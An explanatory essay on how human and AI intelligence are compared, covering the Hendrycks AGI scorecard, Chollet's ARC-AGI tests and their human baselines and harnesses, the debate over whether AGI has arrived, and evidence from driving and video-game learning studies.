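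Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each a tenth of the total score. They divided each domain's points among narrower abilities and gave sample questions for them. Reasoning, for example, includes deduction, planning, understanding what other people know, and working out a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback alone. People grade models by hand against these task descriptions, so different graders can reach different totals. The team scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

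| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both profiles are very uneven. A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't process images or audio. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, but in August 2026 their website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

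One strength of the method is that its ten domains come from a theory that predates the dispute about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that developers can't pass by choosing only the abilities their system is good at. Hendrycks and colleagues still used some discretion in choosing the domains. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard list has 16 broad abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones, including touch and control of movement. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the body, though the two are hard to separate in a skill like driving.

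The main criticism is that the tests may not measure the same abilities in a machine as in a person. One working-memory task is to take a short list of numbers, add another to the end and reverse the order. People have to hold the numbers in mind, but a language model can look back at them in its prompt. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text. The mismatch can also lower a model's score. GPT-4 got no points for questions about the letters in a word. A person who failed those questions might be unable to read, but Hendrycks and colleagues partly blame GPT-4's failure on the way it reads text as tokens.

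Hendrycks and colleagues don't test for measurement invariance. The closest they come is to argue that a model can less easily use a strength to cover for a weakness on narrow tests than on broad tasks. They also recommend rewording questions, in case a model has memorised the originals, and they usually treat success on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions help against memorisation, but they wouldn't help with the list of numbers, where the model can pass without memorising anything. A better check would be whether a model's score in a domain predicts its performance on other tasks as well as it does for people. Olawale Salaudeen of MIT co-authored both this paper and the one by Sühr and colleagues, so the two groups are not entirely opposed.

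People also disagree about what counts as part of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a system uses a search engine to make up for unreliable recall, or a very long prompt to make up for having no lasting memory. The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* objects that they have no clear rule for this. They let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, which arguably uses skill at writing to make up for weak logic. Krakauer makes the related point that people's most distinctive achievements depend on writing and other tools. For the question of design, though, it makes sense to test the model alone, because tools can hide a missing ability, as a notebook can hide its owner's inability to form new memories.

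*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the single total because averaging lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. If graders multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this, noting that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they advise readers to look at the whole profile. Google DeepMind has since published its own list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Legg, whose universal intelligence formula averaged over all computable environments, is a coauthor.

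*A Definition of AGI* gives most of its points for what a system can already do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that breadth here means covering many domains, and that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. Long-term memory storage and the card-sorting task test learning most directly. Together they are worth 11 of the 100 points, and GPT-5 scored zero on both. That fits the view that current models lack a way of learning that people have. But the memory score is partly due to not counting what a model picks up from its prompt, and the total doesn't measure how much experience a person or a model needed to acquire the skills behind the other 89 points.

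## Why do comparisons of people and AI disagree?

François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which Goldfeder and colleagues partly adopted, makes the experience behind a skill part of the measurement. He set it out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \operatorname{average}_{T}\left[\,w_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

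- T is a task, and w_T is the value of reaching a chosen level of skill at it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of experience that leads to that skill, and p_C is its probability.
- G is generalisation difficulty, or how far the test departs from what the learner met in training.
- P is the learner's priors, or how much of what the task needs it had at the start.
- E is the relevant information it gained from experience.

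Suppose two learners start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at a task whose difficulty is 0.6. The one that needs 0.1 of experience scores 2, and the one that needs 0.4 scores 1. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

Chollet's practical substitute is a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes all three versions. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules or steps, and people take about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has at most seven controls, and must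 discover both the rules and the aim. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The puzzles' designers leave out letters, numbers and cultural symbols. They assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. This keeps language models from benefiting directly from the text they were trained on, but it doesn't make the comparison equal. According to the inherited-knowledge explanation, evolution gave people this kind of core knowledge, so a human lead on these puzzles would fit that explanation as well as the architectural one.

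### Which humans?

ARC Prize's leaderboard gives humans 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, and the foundation says people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the first two scores mean different things. Each test also has other human results. For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris and Vong gave the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 1,729 people online. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports results from 407 people who worked in a conference room, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts at the 25 public games.

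| Test | Human figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person's score on the private tasks |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% | Average of the online testers on the public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Tasks that at least two testers solved, wholly or in part |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 62% | Successful attempts, including attempts at puzzles the designers later dropped |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 53% or less | Average on the tasks behind the AI leaderboard |
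| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Games that at least two testers finished |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 42% | Attempts at the public games that reached the end |

The 100% for ARC-AGI-3 is a condition of entry. About ten members of the public tried each game, and if fewer than two finished it, the game went back to its developer. All ten testers finished one of the public games, but only two of fourteen finished another. A panel can easily pass this test even if its members usually fail. If each tester has a 42% chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten finish it is

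$$1 - 0.58^{10} - 10 \times 0.42 \times 0.58^{9} \approx 0.96$$

So the foundation is right that people can solve these games without special training, but that doesn't mean a typical person solves them all. On ARC-AGI-2, whether people were ahead depended on the baseline. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about half the panel's figure but roughly equal to the average tester's. The averages may understate what people can do, though. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard puzzle and trying another.

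The right baseline depends on the question. The average is better for asking how a model compares with an ordinary person, and the best individual is better for asking what a human brain can do. A panel that gets credit for whatever any two of its members solve is a small group, so it is odd to compare it with a single model on a single run. Hassabis's 747 is a more extreme case because it is the work of a whole society.

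### What each side may remember

A model can't play a game without a harness, the software that shows it each new frame and passes back its moves. In July 2026 ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same measure.

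OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said it is fair to use general settings that are open to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, as in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward written notes of its choice. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Both were its best scores across several reasoning settings. Even at the setting ARC Prize labels "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best score with the Standard harness.

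Many outlets compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the games ARC Prize keeps back for testing commercial models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the site's own coverage, explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same provider-neutral interface, the best score still rose from 0.5% at the benchmark's release to 7.8%, then to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for Astra, all in under six months.

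The 62.7% score is better for ranking models, because every company's model faces the same conditions, but the 99.9% score is a fairer basis for comparing Astra with people. Human testers remember why they made each move, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage. The comparison is still imperfect, because Astra could keep exact written notes and the testers had no scratch pad. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code, and it built a maze solver and a program that tracked moving guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

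The people who build the harness can give the model another kind of help. Researchers at Duke University made a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another public game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The first result shows that the model could read the grids and operate the controls, so its score of 0% without the harness had another cause. But the 97.1% partly reflects the intelligence of the researchers who built the harness.

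### Practice before the test

Chollet's puzzles are supposed to be new to the test-taker, which is hard to guarantee for a system that trains on much of the internet. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the training of o3-preview, the first model to make a big advance on that test. The final test used other tasks, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers, but it had practised the format far more than most people who take the test.

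*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code of the older puzzles without being given it. Models receive these puzzles as tables of digits, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested the model, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's code. The foundation suspects that companies' models have trained, by design or by accident, on very large numbers of similar puzzles. A company can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and learn from the successes, and can repeat this millions of times. In Chollet's formula, such practice increases the learner's priors and reduces the difficulty of generalising, so the same test score indicates less intelligence.

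ARC Prize credits Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that practice may have helped, because Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though this is a guess because Anthropic hadn't explained the gain.

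People come to these games with practice too. The designers avoided copying existing video games, but one of the public games still gives the player three lives, and all the public games have levels that get harder. Anyone who grew up with video games would recognise both features. It is probably impossible to make a test equally new to a San Francisco adult and a language model, and a fair report of either one's score would include what each had done before.

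### What the score counts

ARC-AGI-3 scores learning more directly than most benchmarks do, because it counts the moves a player needs on a first encounter. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a moves, the level score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. The opening scores of under 1% therefore didn't mean that models could do less than 1% of what people could. A system that finished every level in three times the human number of moves would have scored only 11%. The models of early 2026 were in fact very poor at these games, but the scoring made them look still worse.

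The human baseline has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which compared a model with the second-best of ten human players. ARC Prize soon replaced that baseline with the median of the players who completed the level, partly because one lucky choice early in a level could decide the second-best score. The median still leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it represents a typical successful player.

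With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. If these games were new to Astra and Astra has the same basic organisation as earlier models, the architectural explanation's prediction of a lasting human lead in sample efficiency failed here. The prediction could still hold for longer or less orderly tasks. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed, deterministic rules and a definite end, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

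Moves are also only one measure of learning efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra was therefore more efficient than the testers in moves but far less efficient in money. Neither comparison includes what Astra and the testers had learned beforehand.

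Comparisons also depend on the pass mark, meaning how often a model must succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found a horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. When they required 80% success, the same runs gave a horizon of about 15 minutes. The 50% horizon might be enough for someone who wants a useful first draft, but someone who can't check the work needs a pass mark even higher than 80%.

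A similar choice arises with jaggedness, the very uneven ability of AI models across tasks that people find about equally hard. Opus 4.6 with the Duke harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, an average of about 49%. That is almost identical to OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, but it would badly mislead anyone predicting the model's score on a third game. Human results on these games are uneven too. On one public game, four of ten testers finished all six levels and two completed none.

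The ARC Prize Foundation dislikes the word "jagged" for AI's uneven abilities. It argues that models reason well only where they have both broad knowledge and training with automatic feedback, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field. If so, the unevenness comes from how models learn, and an average score hides the most informative part of the result. The foundation probably overstates the contrast with people, who also reason better about familiar things.

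### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as poor input, just as a child may fail because she misunderstood the instructions. A fair comparison would put the same limits on people and machines.

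Hu and Frank (2024) measured the effect of such extra demands on language models. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical, for instance, requires it to understand the question as well as the grammar. A less demanding method checks whether the model gives the grammatical version a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Across tests of grammar, word prediction and reasoning, the more demanding methods produced lower scores, and the difference was largest for small models. Some of what looks like a new ability in a larger model may therefore be an ability that smaller models also have but that demanding tests fail to detect.

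Giving people and models unequal instructions can reverse the result of a comparison. Researchers had found that people handle deeply nested sentences, with one clause inside another, more reliably than language models. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions and training while the models had received neither. When he gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that the people might at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

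The opposite error is just as possible. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found both kinds of error with one set of puzzles. They used 480 simple ARC-style tasks, each built around a concept such as "inside" or "above", and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right working from text, while people got 73% right working from pictures.

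But the models' rules relied on the intended concept much less often than people's did. In one task, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the digits that occurred least often and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. This rule fits the examples but would probably fail on a new row where a person's rule would work. When the models received pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, to 6% for o3 without tools. But many of their rules still captured the right idea, and the models often failed because they misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract when they received digits and understated it when they received pictures.

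The models were from 2025, and the team judged by hand which rules counted as intended. A stated rule might also differ from whatever produced the answer, although the rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases the team checked. ARC-AGI-3 leaves less room for such shortcuts, because a player who misunderstands an early level needs the same idea again in later ones.

### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

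The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AI already has general intelligence. Johnson's article for the university sets out their reasoning. They define general intelligence as breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. They don't require physical ability, because disability didn't make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. People also have false memories, so they argue that making things up shouldn't disqualify a model.

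They grade the evidence in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 test at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in mathematical olympiads. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because very few people achieve it. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

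Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this changes the meaning of the term. On their reading, Legg, Hutter and others meant flexible success in unfamiliar environments, and good results on known tests are weak evidence of that. They cite pigeons that learned to sort photographs, even new ones, by whether they contained people, though nobody credits the pigeons with general reasoning. They also describe an experiment in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people were more cautious. The strongest part of their case is again this distinction between performance and competence. Their claim that models can't cope with novelty now looks weaker, at least for games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

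A year before the *Nature* article, Roitblat (2025) argued in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that people do most of the work credited to models. He lists seventeen human contributions, from the number of layers and the training data to the choice of problem and the wording of the prompt, and only one by the model, which is adjusting its parameters. People turn a messy question into one with a clear goal, a fixed set of moves and a way to check the answer, and the machine then searches for a solution. He expected models to be able to repeat published insights but not find new ones. That prediction now looks doubtful, because OpenAI has since credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

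Some items on Roitblat's list are weaker evidence than he suggests. People didn't choose the number of layers in their own brains either, and evolution's part in designing them doesn't count against their intelligence. His point about framing problems is harder to dismiss. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests it, because the model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win, and has to find out what winning involves. Astra could do this, but people had still built a world with seven controls and a definite way to win, which is the kind of well-structured problem Roitblat had in mind. Deciding what to do about a failing school is a less well-structured problem, because part of the difficulty is working out what is wrong.

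Part of this dispute is about facts. Researchers can find out whether a model still succeeds when the format of a task changes, how much similar material it trained on, and how much of the framing people did for it. Better evidence on these questions should change views on both sides.

The rest of the disagreement is about which standard to use, and no experiment will settle it. Chen and colleagues judge models by what they can do compared with individual people. Chollet judges a system by how efficiently it learns, and Roitblat by whether it can handle the whole range of problems people have taken on, including framing those problems. A person could accept every test result so far and still choose any of these standards. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects less to Chen's argument than to the question he set out to answer. Chen and colleagues also hold that an intelligence need not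 be organised like a human one, so even if they are right that machines have reached the human level, people may have reached it by a different design.

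## What does learning to drive show?

Driving requires skills that a grid puzzle doesn't, such as judging distances, predicting what other people will do and steering a heavy machine in real time. People also often cite it as evidence that humans have a special way of learning. A teenager learns to drive in 10 to 50 hours. LeCun's figure was 20, Steven Byrnes uses 30, and an essay on the forum LessWrong that disputes the argument gives "a few dozen". Companies have worked for years, with enormous fleets, to teach machines the same skill. The argument is that machines would need far less training if they learned as people do.

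The fleets are large. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million miles every quarter. Waymo (2026) counts billions more in simulation. The LessWrong essay gives a second-hand figure of 10 billion miles for Tesla, whose customers must supervise its driving software.

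### Thirty hours or sixteen years?

By age 16, a teenager has spent about 93,000 waking hours (16 a day) seeing, moving, crossing roads and sitting in other people's cars. The essay compares these years to pretraining and the driving lessons to a short final stage of training. The table below converts miles into hours, assuming average speeds of 25 miles per hour for Waymo and 30 for Tesla.

| Fleet | Hours of driving | Multiple of 30 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 waking years |
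|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in February 2026, nearly 200 million miles | 8 million | 270,000 | 86 |
| Waymo to the end of June 2026, 271.3 million miles | 10.9 million | 360,000 | 116 |
| Tesla, 10 billion miles | 333 million | 11 million | 3,600 |

Counting the teenager's earlier life makes each gap about 3,100 times smaller. The original comparison is therefore surprising mostly because it leaves those years out, though the remaining gaps still look large.

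But the number of miles Waymo's cars have driven doesn't measure how many miles the software trained on. Waymo's multiple rose from 86 to 116 in a few months, but that doesn't mean its software became a slower learner. Those miles include only trips without a human driver, so the software could already drive when it covered the first of them. Treating them all as training is like treating a taxi driver's whole career as driving lessons. Later versions may have learned from some of these trips, but we can't tell from the total how many.

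The same total also leaves out training such as any practice with a human at the wheel and all the simulated driving. At 25 miles per hour, each billion simulated miles would add 40 million hours, or about 430 times the teenager's waking life. The software's training may also draw on material that has nothing to do with roads. According to the essay, Waymo built its newest simulator from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds. A complete comparison would need the total hours of real and simulated training, which neither company's mileage provides.

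### How good is a driver after thirty hours?

The teenager and the robotaxi also have to meet different standards. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers. In Austin, they found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

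Waymo's own analysis of five metropolitan areas found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Clubic points out that this figure depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate, which includes a 32% adjustment for injury crashes that drivers don't report. In both analyses, Waymo still does better than drivers in general. A teenager with 30 hours' practice is presumably worse than the average driver.

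A teenager who practices for thirty hours at 25 miles per hour covers 750 miles. At the human crash rate in the insurers' study, a driver would have about 0.003 crashes over that distance, so a clean record is almost no evidence of how safe a new driver is. An examiner watches the teenager drive a short route and trusts that they can handle other roads and conditions. A company needs many millions of miles of driving to prove that its cars crash less often than people, however quickly the cars learned to drive.

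Rare events probably also account for some of the extra training. A learner may drive 750 miles without seeing a car coming the wrong way down the road, but already knows what a collision is and why to get out of the way. Waymo uses its simulator to generate events like this. It is unclear how much of Waymo's training is for ordinary driving and how much is for surpassing human drivers, and only the training for ordinary driving should be compared with a teenager's.

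### What players know before a game starts

Researchers can't take away a teenager's first 16 years to see how much they help with learning to drive, but they can make a video game in which past experience is less useful. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, while keeping the same underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew the controls and that they should finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

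| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that also all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
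| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the main visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes.

The most general knowledge helped most. Knowing that a distinct object is worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike, saved more time than knowing what a key is for. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a primitive notion of objects at two months but can't recognise particular objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. The early notion could come from evolution, as the inherited-knowledge explanation suggests, although infants can also learn something in two months.

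A busier screen might slow down any learner, so the team also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces the player could use made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down only when similar things stopped looking alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many moves. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image and so responds to similar patterns in similar ways. The agent's results make it likely that people slowed down mainly because they could no longer use what they already knew.

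Yet that knowledge doesn't account for the whole gap between people and the agent. On the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, more than 1,000 times as many. Hiding all the main visual cues in the larger game slowed people down by a factor of about 11, to 20 minutes. At the pace of the small game, that would be roughly 60,000 key presses, still far fewer than the agent needed for an easier task. The true slowdown may be greater, since many players gave up on the hardest version and the researchers had to raise the pay. Those who stayed could still rely on gravity, the arrow keys and whatever they knew about games. People's remaining advantage over the agent could come from this knowledge or from a better way of learning.

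Earlier knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people headed straight for a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a machine the knowledge

The opposite experiment is to start a machine with some of what people know. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did this with a program called EMPA. It assumes from the start that a game contains objects of various kinds, that some of them pursue goals, and that things happen when objects touch. It has to work out the particular rules. For each candidate set of rules θ, it calculates

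$$p(\theta \mid s,a) \propto p(s \mid \theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

where s is everything it has seen on the screen and a is everything it has done. The first factor on the right is how well the rules predict what happened, and p(θ) is how plausible they were beforehand, which EMPA treats as equal for all of them. If a player touches a red block and dies, for example, rules that make red blocks harmless become very improbable. EMPA explores by arranging contacts between kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. It plans by simulating moves under the most probable rules.

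Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each. Every object was a plain coloured block, so its appearance gave no clue to its purpose. They measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, while one who finishes only two in the same number of steps scores 0.0008. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and was more efficient than people on about two-thirds. Double DQN, a deep learning system that starts without EMPA's prior knowledge, was more than 1,000 times less efficient than people on 45 of them.

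This is good evidence that the right assumptions can produce very fast learning. But EMPA also needed separate procedures for exploring and planning to use those assumptions. When the researchers replaced its exploration with mostly random moves, it failed about as many games as Double DQN. Its success therefore supports both the inherited-knowledge and the architectural explanations.

EMPA had two kinds of help that no driver gets. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and its hypotheses used the same language as the rules written by the games' designers. So the correct rules were among its candidates, though with ten kinds of object there were more than 10 to the power 37 candidates. Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people's own knowledge comes from, whether machines could acquire it from experience alone, and whether EMPA's method would work where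 its assumptions fit less well.

### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero V2 learns quickly with much less help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested it on 26 Atari games, which it learned from the screen images. It builds a model of how each game responds, tries out moves in that model before choosing one, and later goes back over old experience with the improved model. It had about two hours of play per game. According to Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, the professional human tester had the same amount of practice.

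The usual score compares the system with both the tester and random play:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{system}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human tester gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, both above the human level. It beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games. The mean overstates how well it did on a typical game, because about half of it comes from Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix.

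On other games the system scored far below the human tester. In Private Eye it scored 99.8 points and the tester scored 69,571, which gives a normalised score of 0.001. In Seaquest it scored 1,974 against 42,055. According to the LessWrong essay, the tester beat every deep learning system in the comparison on nine games, most of which need long exploration or reward the player only after a long delay. That fits Dubey's results, since a person who recognises a key or a door has some idea of where to go before earning any points.

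EfficientZero V2 is a counterexample to the claim that neural networks always need much more practice than people. Its wins are more striking because it started each game with random parameters, while the human tester had a lifetime of seeing and acting. That prior knowledge could also explain the system's failures, so they are weaker evidence that people have a better way of learning.

Byrnes objects to this way of counting. Even if AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules, he would still want to know about all 40 million games it played against itself. He says people rehearse in their heads too, but someone replaying yesterday's drive takes in little of the world around them, so rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding to it. Only real examples matter to an engineer who has few of them and plenty of computing power, but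 Byrnes has a good case for also counting imagined ones, including Waymo's simulated miles, when comparing AI with the brain.

### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data, because the teenager also has years of other experience. He proposes a fairer test, in which any known general-purpose learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds such as Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books. It would then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes maintains that no existing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He concludes that the brain can do things no current algorithm can, even with the same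 data.

This is a much stronger argument than the one about fleets, because a long childhood no longer explains the difference. The essay's author largely concedes the facts. He agrees that nobody can yet teach a model to drive the way a person learns, and he thinks a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially about how a model of the world could keep learning and apply its knowledge in new places. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a small step towards what Byrnes asks for, since a model with broad earlier training learned new games in fewer moves than people. But those games wait for the player to move, while a driver has to react in real time, for example when a child runs into the road.

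Byrnes's inference from the lack of an existing system is less secure. Companies may not have tried his recipe at a large enough scale, and a company that sells cars has little reason to train a network on Minecraft first. The test also equalises only what each learner experiences in its lifetime, so it doesn't account for the head start evolution gives a newborn. EMPA shows how much the right starting assumptions can matter, at least in simple games. A network could therefore fail Byrnes's test because it lacked inherited knowledge, even if its way of learning were as good as ours.

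### The size of the network in the car

The essay's author puts more weight on size. The software that steers a car has to run on a computer in the car, and Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter, that is room for at most

$$\frac{16\times10^{9}\times 8}{4}=32\times10^{9}$$

or 32 billion parameters, before leaving any space for the rest of the system. The human brain has an estimated 150 trillion synapses. If a parameter is worth one synapse, the brain is about 4,700 times larger. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance, by a formula that the next section explains, so a small network has to make up for its size with far more examples. On this view, more miles and better simulators bring a car closer to the best its network can do, but going further may require a bigger onboard computer.

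There is some direct evidence that size helps when data are scarce. Schwarzer and colleagues reached human-level scores on the same two-hour Atari test partly by making the network much larger. But size was not enough by itself. An earlier system, which already reset some of its parameters at intervals, gained little or nothing from a wider network. Schwarzer and colleagues' system kept improving as its network grew wider, but they had also changed how it trained, for instance by making the resets more drastic.

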